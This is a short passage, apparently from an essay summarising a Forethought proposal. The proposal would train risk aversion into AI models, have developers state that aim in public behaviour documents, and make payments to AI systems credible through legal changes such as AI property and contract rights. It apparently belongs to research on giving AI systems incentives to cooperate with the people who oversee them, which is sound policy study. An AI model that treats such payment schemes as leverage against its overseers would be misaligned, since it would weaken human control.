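Users could not set the risk aversion that Forethought proposes, because it would be trained into the model. Developers would have to choose $a$, and Forethought suggests that they state the aim in the public documents that describe how their models should behave. But developers could not make the whole scheme work alone, because some of the stronger ways to make the payments credible, such as giving AI systems the right to own property and enter into contracts, would require changes in the law.
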